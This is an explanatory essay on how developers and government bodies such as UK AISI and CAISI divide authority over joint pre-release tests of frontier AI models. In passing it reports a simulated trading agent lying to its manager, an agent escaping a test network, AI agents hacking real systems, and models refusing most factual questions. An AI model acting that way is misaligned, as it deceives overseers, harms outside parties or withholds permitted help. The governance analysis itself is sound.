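# Who is in charge and who answers when developers and governments jointly test frontier AI models

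## Who takes part in a joint test and what has to be decided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. Before a developer releases one, the developer and, increasingly, governments want to know whether it could help someone do things like break into a company's network or get past a difficult step in making a biological weapon. In a pre-release test, testers give the model questions and tasks, score the results against those of human experts or older models, and report to the developer before launch. The test is joint when at least two separate organisations have some authority over the model, the environment in which it runs or the findings.

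Tests vary widely in how much work they take. UK AISI, the UK government's testing body, was piloting three tiers of testing when it published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before its name changed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The light tier consists of automated tests and takes a few days to run. The standard tier takes one to two weeks and adds attempts by hand to draw out the model's abilities, with some red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help. The elevated tier is used after a large jump in capability or a worrying earlier result. It can last several weeks and can include trials of whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In some tests, testers also connect the model to software tools and let it work through many steps as an "agent",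 often to reach a "flag" hidden on a target computer. If the test environment has a security flaw, an agent may have many ways to hurt people during the test, while a model that only answers questions has few.

Testers often receive a more dangerous model than the public will. Developers train their products to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them, so a refusal shows only that the safeguard held on that occasion, not whether the model could have done the task. Users can also get past safeguards. When the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) tested this on 2023 models with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke one model's safeguards at once, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. The institute therefore asks developers for a "Helpful Only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants to be able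 to switch safeguards off and train the model further. In the United States, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That document comes from CAISI's parent body, the national standards institute NIST. The UK institute has conceded that evaluators' own work might produce a system riskier than the one they received.

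Joint testing grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they declared that they would work together on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. Britain launched its institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the same summit. According to its chronology, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It became CAISI in June 2025 and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft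 and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older agreements continued on updated terms. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for such tests, and in the autumn CAISI took its present name, CAISSI.

### The parties and what each knows

The developer built the model and knows it best. Its staff know what their own tests found, which ways of prompting bring out the model's abilities, what safeguards the released product will have and when the company hopes to launch. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions with them before and during a test, because an outsider working alone may miss what the model can do. But the developer does not know the outside testers' questions in full, or how its competitors' unreleased models performed on them.

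UK AISI, in Britain's science and technology ministry, and CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, are civilian institutes that see models from several companies, so they can compare one company's model with another's in a way that neither company can. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

Security agencies bring knowledge of adversaries. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, since these require very sensitive knowledge. An intelligence officer may be able to tell whether a model's answer would help a particular hostile group or only repeat what that group already has. In the United States, experts from several agencies take part in national security tests of AI models through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its first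 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

Contractors build tasks or whole test environments. For UK AISI's early work on cyber-attacks, experts at the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack down into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and extracting data, on which the institute could score a model. The contractor that builds an environment knows which machines are imitations, which connections lead to the real internet and where containment is weak. It may know much less about the model that will be tested there.

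Independent evaluators are private bodies such as METR, which studies how far AI agents can act on their own, and Apollo Research. In one Apollo test, a simulated trading agent used an insider tip in 70% of runs and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. These evaluators have specialised methods and no model of their own to sell, but they can examine a developer's model only as far as their access allows.

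Outsiders are the companies, hospitals and private individuals whose systems a model could reach if it left the test environment. They know what normal traffic on their own networks looks like and may be the first to notice an intrusion. However, they do not know that a test is under way, and neither did the organisations hit in the incidents of 2026. They have not signed any agreement and have no part in the decisions.

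### The seven decisions

Most disputes over who should be in charge of a joint test come down to who should hold one or more of these decisions.

1. Setting the scope: choosing which model to test, for which dangers and by which methods, and which systems the model may touch.
2. Granting access: handing over the model, in a given version, with given safeguards on or off, to named people for a fixed time.
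3. Approving the environment: accepting that the computers, networks and tools around the model are secure enough for the test to begin.
4. Stopping the run: halting the test while it is in progress. A party has stop authority if the others recognise its right to do this at once, without anyone's consent.
5. Reporting an incident: deciding that an event must go to someone outside the test team, to whom and how soon. A test incident is an event in which a model under test acts outside the permitted scope or affects an outside party.
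6. Publishing the findings: deciding what the public, other governments and other developers may learn, and when.
7. Releasing the model: putting it on the market or otherwise into use, with or without changes that the test prompted.

Holding one of these does not automatically bring the next. Britain deliberately separates testing from release. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute would not be responsible for release decisions, and the AI Safety Institute added in 2024 that it is not a regulator and gives feedback without any warranty of accuracy. The institute can choose what to test for and tell the developer what it finds, but the developer can still release the model.

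Running a test also does not give the tester a right to publish the results. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a press account, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* confirmed that the centre had stopped making its reports public, but not that the administration had ordered it to. The article also reported that Congress had begun in August to ask why publication had stopped.

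Scope and access are also separate decisions. UK AISI can request what it needs, including Helpful Only versions, but the developer decides whether to provide it. The two decisions still affect each other. A developer that allows ten days between handover and launch has ruled out the elevated tier of testing, even if the institute would have chosen it. To avoid this, UK AISI has considered doing most of the testing earlier, on "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but it said that how similar they must be is an open question.

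The authority to stop a test is the hardest to assign, because the ability to halt a run and the right to do so can lie with different people. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut the connection. If it runs inside a classified facility, government staff control the run and the developer may not be able to watch. NIST wrote that the agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments; Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported without qualification that such testing will happen. NIST did not say in its announcement who approves the environment, who may halt a run or who must report an incident. The agreements themselves may settle all of this, since the announcement only summarizes them.

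### Responsibility, accountability, command and liaison

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or prevent a harm. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A chain of command passes binding instructions down and reports up. A liaison carries information between organisations without commanding either. An engineer at a contractor, for example, may be responsible for sealing a test network, take instructions from the developer and be accountable only to her own employer.

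The official texts say a lot about responsibility and liaison but very little about the rest. At Bletchley the participants called safety a "shared responsibility". Developers were to devise and conduct safety testing, while governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that external tests took place. This divides the duties but does not establish who may give orders. The texts also differ on who leads, since the UK government, in its statement as chair of the summit, described the same understanding as "state-led testing".

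The Commerce Secretary designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, which makes its formal role towards companies that of a liaison. CAISI also chairs TRAINS, but NIST describes the member agencies as lending their expertise and equipment, and mentions no power to instruct the National Security Agency or any other member. It has also become less clear who commands the centre's own staff. They formally belong to the Commerce Department, but the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

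The standard account of accountability comes from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these have to be present. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens argues, there is only a "non-committal provision of information". Publishing documents for anyone to read is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Giving orders in advance is control, which is broader than accountability because the person under orders may never have to justify anything.

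On this definition, it is doubtful whether a voluntary pre-release test counts as accountability. The developer supplies information, and the institute asks questions and forms a view. The test can be voluntary, since Bovens counts self-imposed obligations such as voluntary audits. But an institute that disclaims any part in the release decision can impose few consequences. Bovens does allow for consequences imposed by others. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, often has no power to enforce its advice and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Parliament can only do this if it knows what the auditor found. If an institute's findings stay secret, the people who could act on them in its place cannot do so, so the decision to publish affects accountability more than its position near the end of the list suggests.

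A second difficulty arises after something goes wrong. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands: because many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Suppose an agent escapes from a joint test, and each party contributed to the escape but can blame the others. The contractor left a network route open. The developer had switched off the safeguards at the institute's request. The institute had written an open-ended task, and a security agency had pressed for realism. An independent evaluator saw odd traffic but had no right to stop the run.

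Bovens says a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual according to their contribution. He had large public organisations in mind, and his scheme fits a joint test badly because there is no single organisation to hold to account. The separate chains of command may also have no common top below a head of government, or none at all when the developer is a private company.

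Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, is more hopeful and advises describing the failure narrowly. (He uses "responsibility" to mean having contributed to an outcome, not having had a duty.) Nobody may be answerable for all the environmental harm of an oil spill, but somebody can be answerable for skipping the usual precautions while drilling the well. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and argue against concluding too quickly that, in principle, nobody is responsible when people act jointly. Thompson accepts that the individual faults added together may still fall short of the harm. He therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance to watch the structure and repair it, so that somebody is answerable for the next failure. For joint tests, the seven decisions make narrow description possible. There may be no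 good answer to who caused the break-in, but there should be one to who approved the network, provided that the parties settled it before the run.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Outsiders seldom learn how the parties settled these matters, because almost everything about the tests is confidential. It is confidential for four separate reasons, and each excludes different people.

The need to protect trade secrets keeps competitors out of joint tests, along with the press and the public until launch. A developer does not want rivals to learn what its next model can do or when it will appear. UK AISI gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name. It restricts information to named lists of staff, so most of the institute's own employees don't have access to it either. When the institute published test results in May 2024, it declined to say which companies' models it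 had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

Only people with a security clearance can take part in tests that use classified threat information, which can exclude independent evaluators, contractors and the developer's own engineers. For example, the threshold that decides which models US Executive Order 14409 covers is classified. UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security to a developer. A company may therefore hand over its model without learning everything the testers found.

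Testers protect their questions mainly from the developer. If the questions reach the people who train the model, it can learn the answers, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and wants "non-logging guarantees", promises by the developer not to record what the testers type. A developer might fairly object that it cannot check a result without seeing the method. The institute accepts that it has to share enough for companies to trust its findings, but has not settled how much that is.

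Securing the model means preventing theft. Criminals and foreign intelligence services could use a stolen copy without safeguards, or stolen notes on how to strip the safeguards from the released version. The risk of theft is a reason to limit the number of testers and sites, and therefore a reason against including independent evaluators and contractors, even when nobody doubts their honesty.

The reasons for confidentiality also expire at different times. A launch date needs to stay secret only until the launch, and test questions only while testers still use them, but a model without safeguards stays dangerous for as long as its abilities are unusual. A blanket appeal to confidentiality hides these differences. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary framework without disclosing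 the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin to use it. The White House had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Withholding the metrics may well protect the tests, but it is harder to see which of the four reasons would justify withholding the starting date or a plain statement of who may stop a run.

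## The case for leaving developers in command

In the arrangement closest to current American practice, the developer holds all seven decisions and shares one only when it chooses to. It gives government testers a version of its model and listens to their findings, but it doesn't take orders from them. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that leans toward this arrangement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration was keeping its earlier position that AI companies police themselves.

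The case for leaving the developer in command is that it knows the model, controls the weights, can act fastest and is the obvious party to blame if something goes wrong.

By the time an outsider first sees a model, its developer has worked with it and its predecessors for months. If the model fails to find a flaw in a piece of software, a government tester may conclude that it can't do the task, while the developer's engineers may know that it succeeds with more time or better tools. The engineers are also more likely to notice odd behaviour during a test run, because they know how the model usually behaves. However, they know much less about what an enemy could do with it. OpenAI conceded in its blueprint for a federal framework that the US government has capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise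 in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to give it a large say in how to run a test, but a weak reason to let it decide alone which dangers to test for.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can end anyone's access at once, so defenders of developer command can argue that it gives the right to stop a test to the party that is able to stop it. This argument is no longer persuasive when the model runs inside a government facility.

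Speed matters because an agent can try many ways into a network in the time officials need to arrange a call. The developer can end the run right away, but only once someone notices that something is wrong. Eastland reported a series of high-profile hacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026, one of which targeted an Australian government website, so a developer that controls its agents may still fail to stop them in time. The argument from speed also doesn't require that only the developer have the authority to stop a run. A government tester who sees the problem first could have it too.

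A developer in sole command cannot blame anyone else for a failure. If an institute approved the test network and an agent then escaped from it, the developer could blame the institute. A developer that made every decision itself has no such excuse, which reduces Thompson's problem of many hands. It also has a reason to secure the network properly, since it expects to bear the consequences of a failure. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum as well as someone to blame. A court or a customer might serve as one if they learned what had happened, but they may never learn it if the developer also decides what to report and publish.

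### What the American agreements give the government

Public knowledge of the American testing agreements comes from announcements and press reports. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release and the two sides would research how to evaluate and reduce risks together. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) added that the institute intended to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with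 its British counterpart on recommendations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the deal. In a post quoted by SC Magazine, he wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". The deal was easy for a developer to welcome because it gave OpenAI expert testers whose advice it could decline.

Both companies later renegotiated their agreements. In May 2026 NIST said that the revised partnerships reflected the AI Action Plan (the administration's July 2025 policy programme) and the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI. It did not say which terms had changed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI leads national security assessments of models under the plan, and regulators are to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. If regulators do so, a test that a developer volunteered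 for and controlled could later count against it in a regulator's decision.

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI together, and with them all five major American developers, by Tom's Hardware's count, were included. CAISI can test their models before and after release. Testing after release is useful because developers keep changing their products and users find ways around safeguards that testers didn't anticipate. Developers "frequently", rather than always, reduce or remove safeguards for these tests, which suggests that they decide case by case, although the agreements might contain a rule on it.

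NIST listed the purposes of the agreements as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and international competition. The government can therefore gain something from a test even if the developer changes nothing. NIST has counted more than 40 completed evaluations, which shows that developers cooperate and supports the case for voluntary rather than compulsory testing. But NIST did not say how many of these tests took place before release, or how often a developer fixed or delayed a model because of one. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the government's advice has much effect.

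Classified testing fits developer command least well of anything in the agreements, because the developer gives up some control over the weights. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had teamed up with the nonprofit OpenMined in March to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods become good enough for classified questions, the developer might eventually be able to keep control of its model without the government having to reveal its questions.

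A developer that gives CAISI access to its models may also be giving access to the agencies of the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Institutes of Health. NIST says the taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members develop new tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises. Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

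This is convenient for a developer, which can deal with one office and still get advice from more than ten agencies. It may also be uncomfortable, because a company happy to show its model to a civilian institute may be less happy to show it to an intelligence agency. NIST has not said in its announcements whether a developer can turn a particular agency away. If it cannot, the other agencies are less clearly "invited partners" than CAISI is.

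### What a liaison cannot order

CAISI's job as industry's contact in government is "to facilitate testing, collaborative research and best practice development". A liaison can bring the right people together and pass warnings between them. It can ask a developer for a version of its model without safeguards or for another week before launch, and it can pass a company's complaint to an agency that is asking for too much.

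Suppose that on the eighth day of a ten-day test, experts from the Department of Energy find that a model gives unusually good help with a dangerous chemical process. CAISI can take the finding to the developer and urge it to delay the launch. As far as the public accounts of the agreements show, CAISI cannot order the developer to delay, hand over more of the model or tell anyone else about the finding. It also has no published power to make the department show the developer the classified part of its reasoning. The developer may then have to decide whether to delay an expensive launch because of a warning it cannot fully check.

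A liaison may still have considerable influence. Executives who ignore a CAISI warning know that its staff can repeat it to colleagues elsewhere in government, some of whom buy AI products or enforce the law. But this influence depends on how much the rest of the government listens to CAISI, and CAISI's position is not very secure. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the centre lacked permanent legal standing and that bills to provide it had not passed.

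### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also invite other developers to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, and each published a report on 27 August. This is the best-documented joint test in which companies made all the decisions.

Each company ran its own tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were already on the market, and both companies used a public API, the connection through which outside programmers pay to use a model, so neither needed a copy of the other's weights. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models to allow the tests.

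*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. The researchers mainly wanted to know what harmful actions the models would attempt if they had the chance. For the largest part of the work, they used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 as an automated auditor. It started from about 250 prompts and produced thousands of long conversations in invented settings. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and staff read some of them. In these settings, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. But o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall.

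OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 at keeping a secret password that users tried to extract, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. On tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

Each company published unflattering findings about a competitor, though no government required it to. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. OpenAI wrote that the exercise had tested its models in new scenarios and supported its existing research priorities. This is good evidence that developers can organise useful outside testing themselves.

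It also supports the claim that a developer knows its own model best, since even these expert testers had trouble with a rival's product. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that need a model's private reasoning text, and they left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with their tools. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, partly because each had better access to its own models and more experience with them.

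But the exercise did not involve the hardest decisions. The models were already public, so nobody had to decide whether to release them. OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5, in early August, several weeks before the public could read either report. The Anthropic tests took place in simulated settings, so a model that tried to email a journalist reached nobody. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps also to be gentle. A government institute has no model of its own for the developer to criticise in return.

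OpenAI wrote that more standard testing tools would have made the tests between companies easier, and that bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI are particularly valuable in that area. It did not present tests between companies as a replacement for these institutes.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the clearest official statement of what developers should do if they remain in charge. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) listed the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

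1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
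4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

All four layers leave the company in command. The Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The auditor's main task is also narrower than a pre-release tester's. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which may or may not involve testing what a new model can do. The committee is something like a forum in Bovens's sense, because directors can question executives and usually dismiss them. But directors have a duty to the company, and the people an escaped model might harm have no seat on the committee.

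The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Outlook India's analysis, *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*, says that a company that breaks its commitments may face political, investor and reputational pressure, but that the Accord gives the government no new power to fine it or block a model. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify" the steps in law over time.

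Critics doubted that this was enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, citing the recent hacking incidents. The AP also reported that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to, and that several had previously committed to independent evaluators.

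The Accord now has a timetable, at least. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the year. They committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but they would help more if the companies also had to publish what the auditors find.

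### Nobody outside the company can delay a release

The most serious objection to leaving developers in command is that they can release a model even when every outside tester thinks it is dangerous. They have commercial reasons to do so, since a delay costs them revenue and may let a competitor launch first, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

One reply is that developers do hold models back. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay, but not what it would do if its own staff thought a model safe and a government tester disagreed, which is when a power to delay would matter.

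Another reply is that a power to delay releases would make voluntary testing worse. Developers now hand over unreleased models, often with the safeguards off, partly because they risk little by doing so. If CAISI could hold up a launch, a company might submit its model later, share less about it or stop taking part. The testers would then have power over releases but less of the information they need to use it well. This is a real drawback, but only while companies are free to refuse the test. A law that required both the test and a waiting period would remove that choice.

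Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's model Mythos had prompted the White House to consider a mandatory review of models before release. The news emerged one day before the agreements of May 2026. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary framework instead. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden described this as a continuation of the Biden administration's approach, under which leading developers promised in 2023 to test their systems before release.

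Defenders can also say that a mistaken release is often reversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards, and CAISI's access after release may help the developer see when to do so. This works for problems that develop slowly, but it works badly if one user can do great harm in the first week. It does not work at all if the developer has published the weights, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The case for leaving release to the developer is therefore much stronger for ordinary flaws than for the severe dangers that national security testers look for.

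### When the testing partner is also an opponent

The invited-partner model also assumes the developer and the government are on reasonably good terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month phase-out of the government's use of Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open when Tom's Hardware described the dispute in early May.

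During the same period, Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, so it was showing unreleased models to one part of the government while another part was trying to stop using its products. The two parts were partly connected, because the Defense Department was a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce. Whether the department's staff took part in tests of Anthropic's models is not public.

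The dispute seems to have affected the testing centre too. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the post.

A defender of developer command can cite all this. If a government might punish a company for its policy on weapons, the company has good reason not to let that government command its tests. Officials with such power could drag out a test to delay a launch, or demand a version of the model without safeguards and use it for purposes the company had refused to support. A developer that controls access can at least refuse to extend the test or hand over that version.

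But the dispute also raises doubts about how voluntary the tests are. A company that fears losing government business, or has already lost some, may not feel free to turn down a request from CAISI. It may accept testers or conditions that it would otherwise refuse, and the public would still hear that it had agreed. Testers under political pressure may also go easy on a company that the government favours. In either case, outsiders have less reason to trust the findings.

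The best reply is to separate the testers from the officials who buy AI systems or are in disputes with developers. There is some evidence that this can work, since Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached new terms during the Pentagon dispute. But the removal of Burns and the informal reporting to a White House office that the Associated Press described suggest that the separation is fragile. A developer in Anthropic's position has a strong claim to decide who receives its model and what they may do with it, but a much weaker claim to decide alone whether to tell a hospital that the model broke into the hospital's network during a test.

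## The case for putting security agencies in charge

The main reason for letting security agencies direct joint tests is that they can sometimes tell which computers a hostile government wants to break into. A developer can measure how good its model is at breaking into computers, but it usually cannot identify those targets. The agencies would decide which dangers to test for, judge which models need special handling, and run the most sensitive tests on their own premises.

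Suppose a model finds a way into the control software of water plants. The developer's engineers can see that this took skill. An intelligence analyst may know that a foreign military unit has spent two years trying to get into the same software, which makes the result much more alarming, or that the unit got in long ago, which makes it less alarming. The analyst's agency could explain this only to developer staff with a clearance, and sometimes not even to them, because the explanation would reveal how the agency found out. It is simpler for the people who already have the intelligence to direct the test.

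Security agencies also have staff with security clearances and buildings designed to keep foreign spies out. A model without safeguards is worth stealing, and a small evaluation company would struggle to protect it from a determined state. Even people who want a large role for civilian testers accept much of this. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing models and, where possible, publishing its research, but he also called the expertise and resources of the National Security Agency (NSA) "critical" (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

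An agency can also let one official, such as its head, make the final decision. If several parties disagree about whether a model is dangerous, they may not resolve the dispute before launch. A single official can decide quickly, and everyone knows afterwards who made the decision, which reduces Thompson's problem of many hands. Sole command by the developer also reduces that problem, but an agency official has superiors in government who can question and dismiss him.

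These advantages depend on the danger being tested for. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, knows a great deal about cyber-attacks but has no special expertise in growing viruses. The argument therefore supports giving different agencies the lead on different dangers. The Trump administration has so far given the NSA a formal lead on one of these dangers.

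### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a scheme for testing frontier models before their release: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Treasury also has a security role under section 2, which tells it to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

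The three have to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST), but they don't have to follow the advice they get. The order does not mention CAISI itself.

Under clause (a), the three leads develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests for comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other War Department representatives. The clause doesn't list Treasury or Commerce among those consulted, so Treasury helps develop the tests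 but has no guaranteed say in that determination.

It is not entirely clear what "such a determination" covers. Grammatically, it seems to mean the threshold. The law firm Cooley reads it to mean that the director also designates individual models (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, pointed out that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, not a civilian body such as NIST. Senator Budd thought the order also let the director decide when to share assessments. On the law firms' reading, the director alone designates a covered frontier model after hearing from the others. The order has no appeal procedure and includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

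Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised developers of models with strong cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask, because the benchmark is classified. A developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

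The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered four would still comply with the order. The period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. The order does not define "trusted partners" or establish who prevails if the government and the developer disagree about a partner.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer. They should stop a government employee from leaking the model, for example, or an agency from passing its design to a competitor. The requirement on use could matter most with the NSA, which might otherwise be tempted to keep and use a model that is good at finding software flaws. The details depend on the White House's unpublished framework.

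Under clause (c), "this section" does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. A developer can therefore receive the designation, refuse access and still launch without breaking the order. The clause does not limit what the government may do under other laws.

| Task in section 3 | Leads | Consulted | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST | The three leads together |
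| Setting the threshold and, on the law firms' reading, designating models | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, other War Department representatives | NSA director |
| Designing the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with developers | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST | The three leads; each developer decides whether to join |
| Choosing trusted partners | Government and developer | Not stated | Not stated |

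Accounts of the order differ on who does the technical work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the NSA first among the agencies building the benchmark and does not list Treasury for that task, although it puts Treasury first for the framework. Tom's Hardware named the NSA, CISA and NIST as the benchmark's builders. The Congressional Research Service report concludes that the order leaves "unclear" which organisations should carry out technical activities such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

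The order therefore supports agency command less than it first appears to. It gives the NSA's director one important decision, which models count as dangerous, and leaves access and release to the developer. Section 3 does not specify who approves the test environment, who can stop a run or who must report an incident, though the unpublished framework may.

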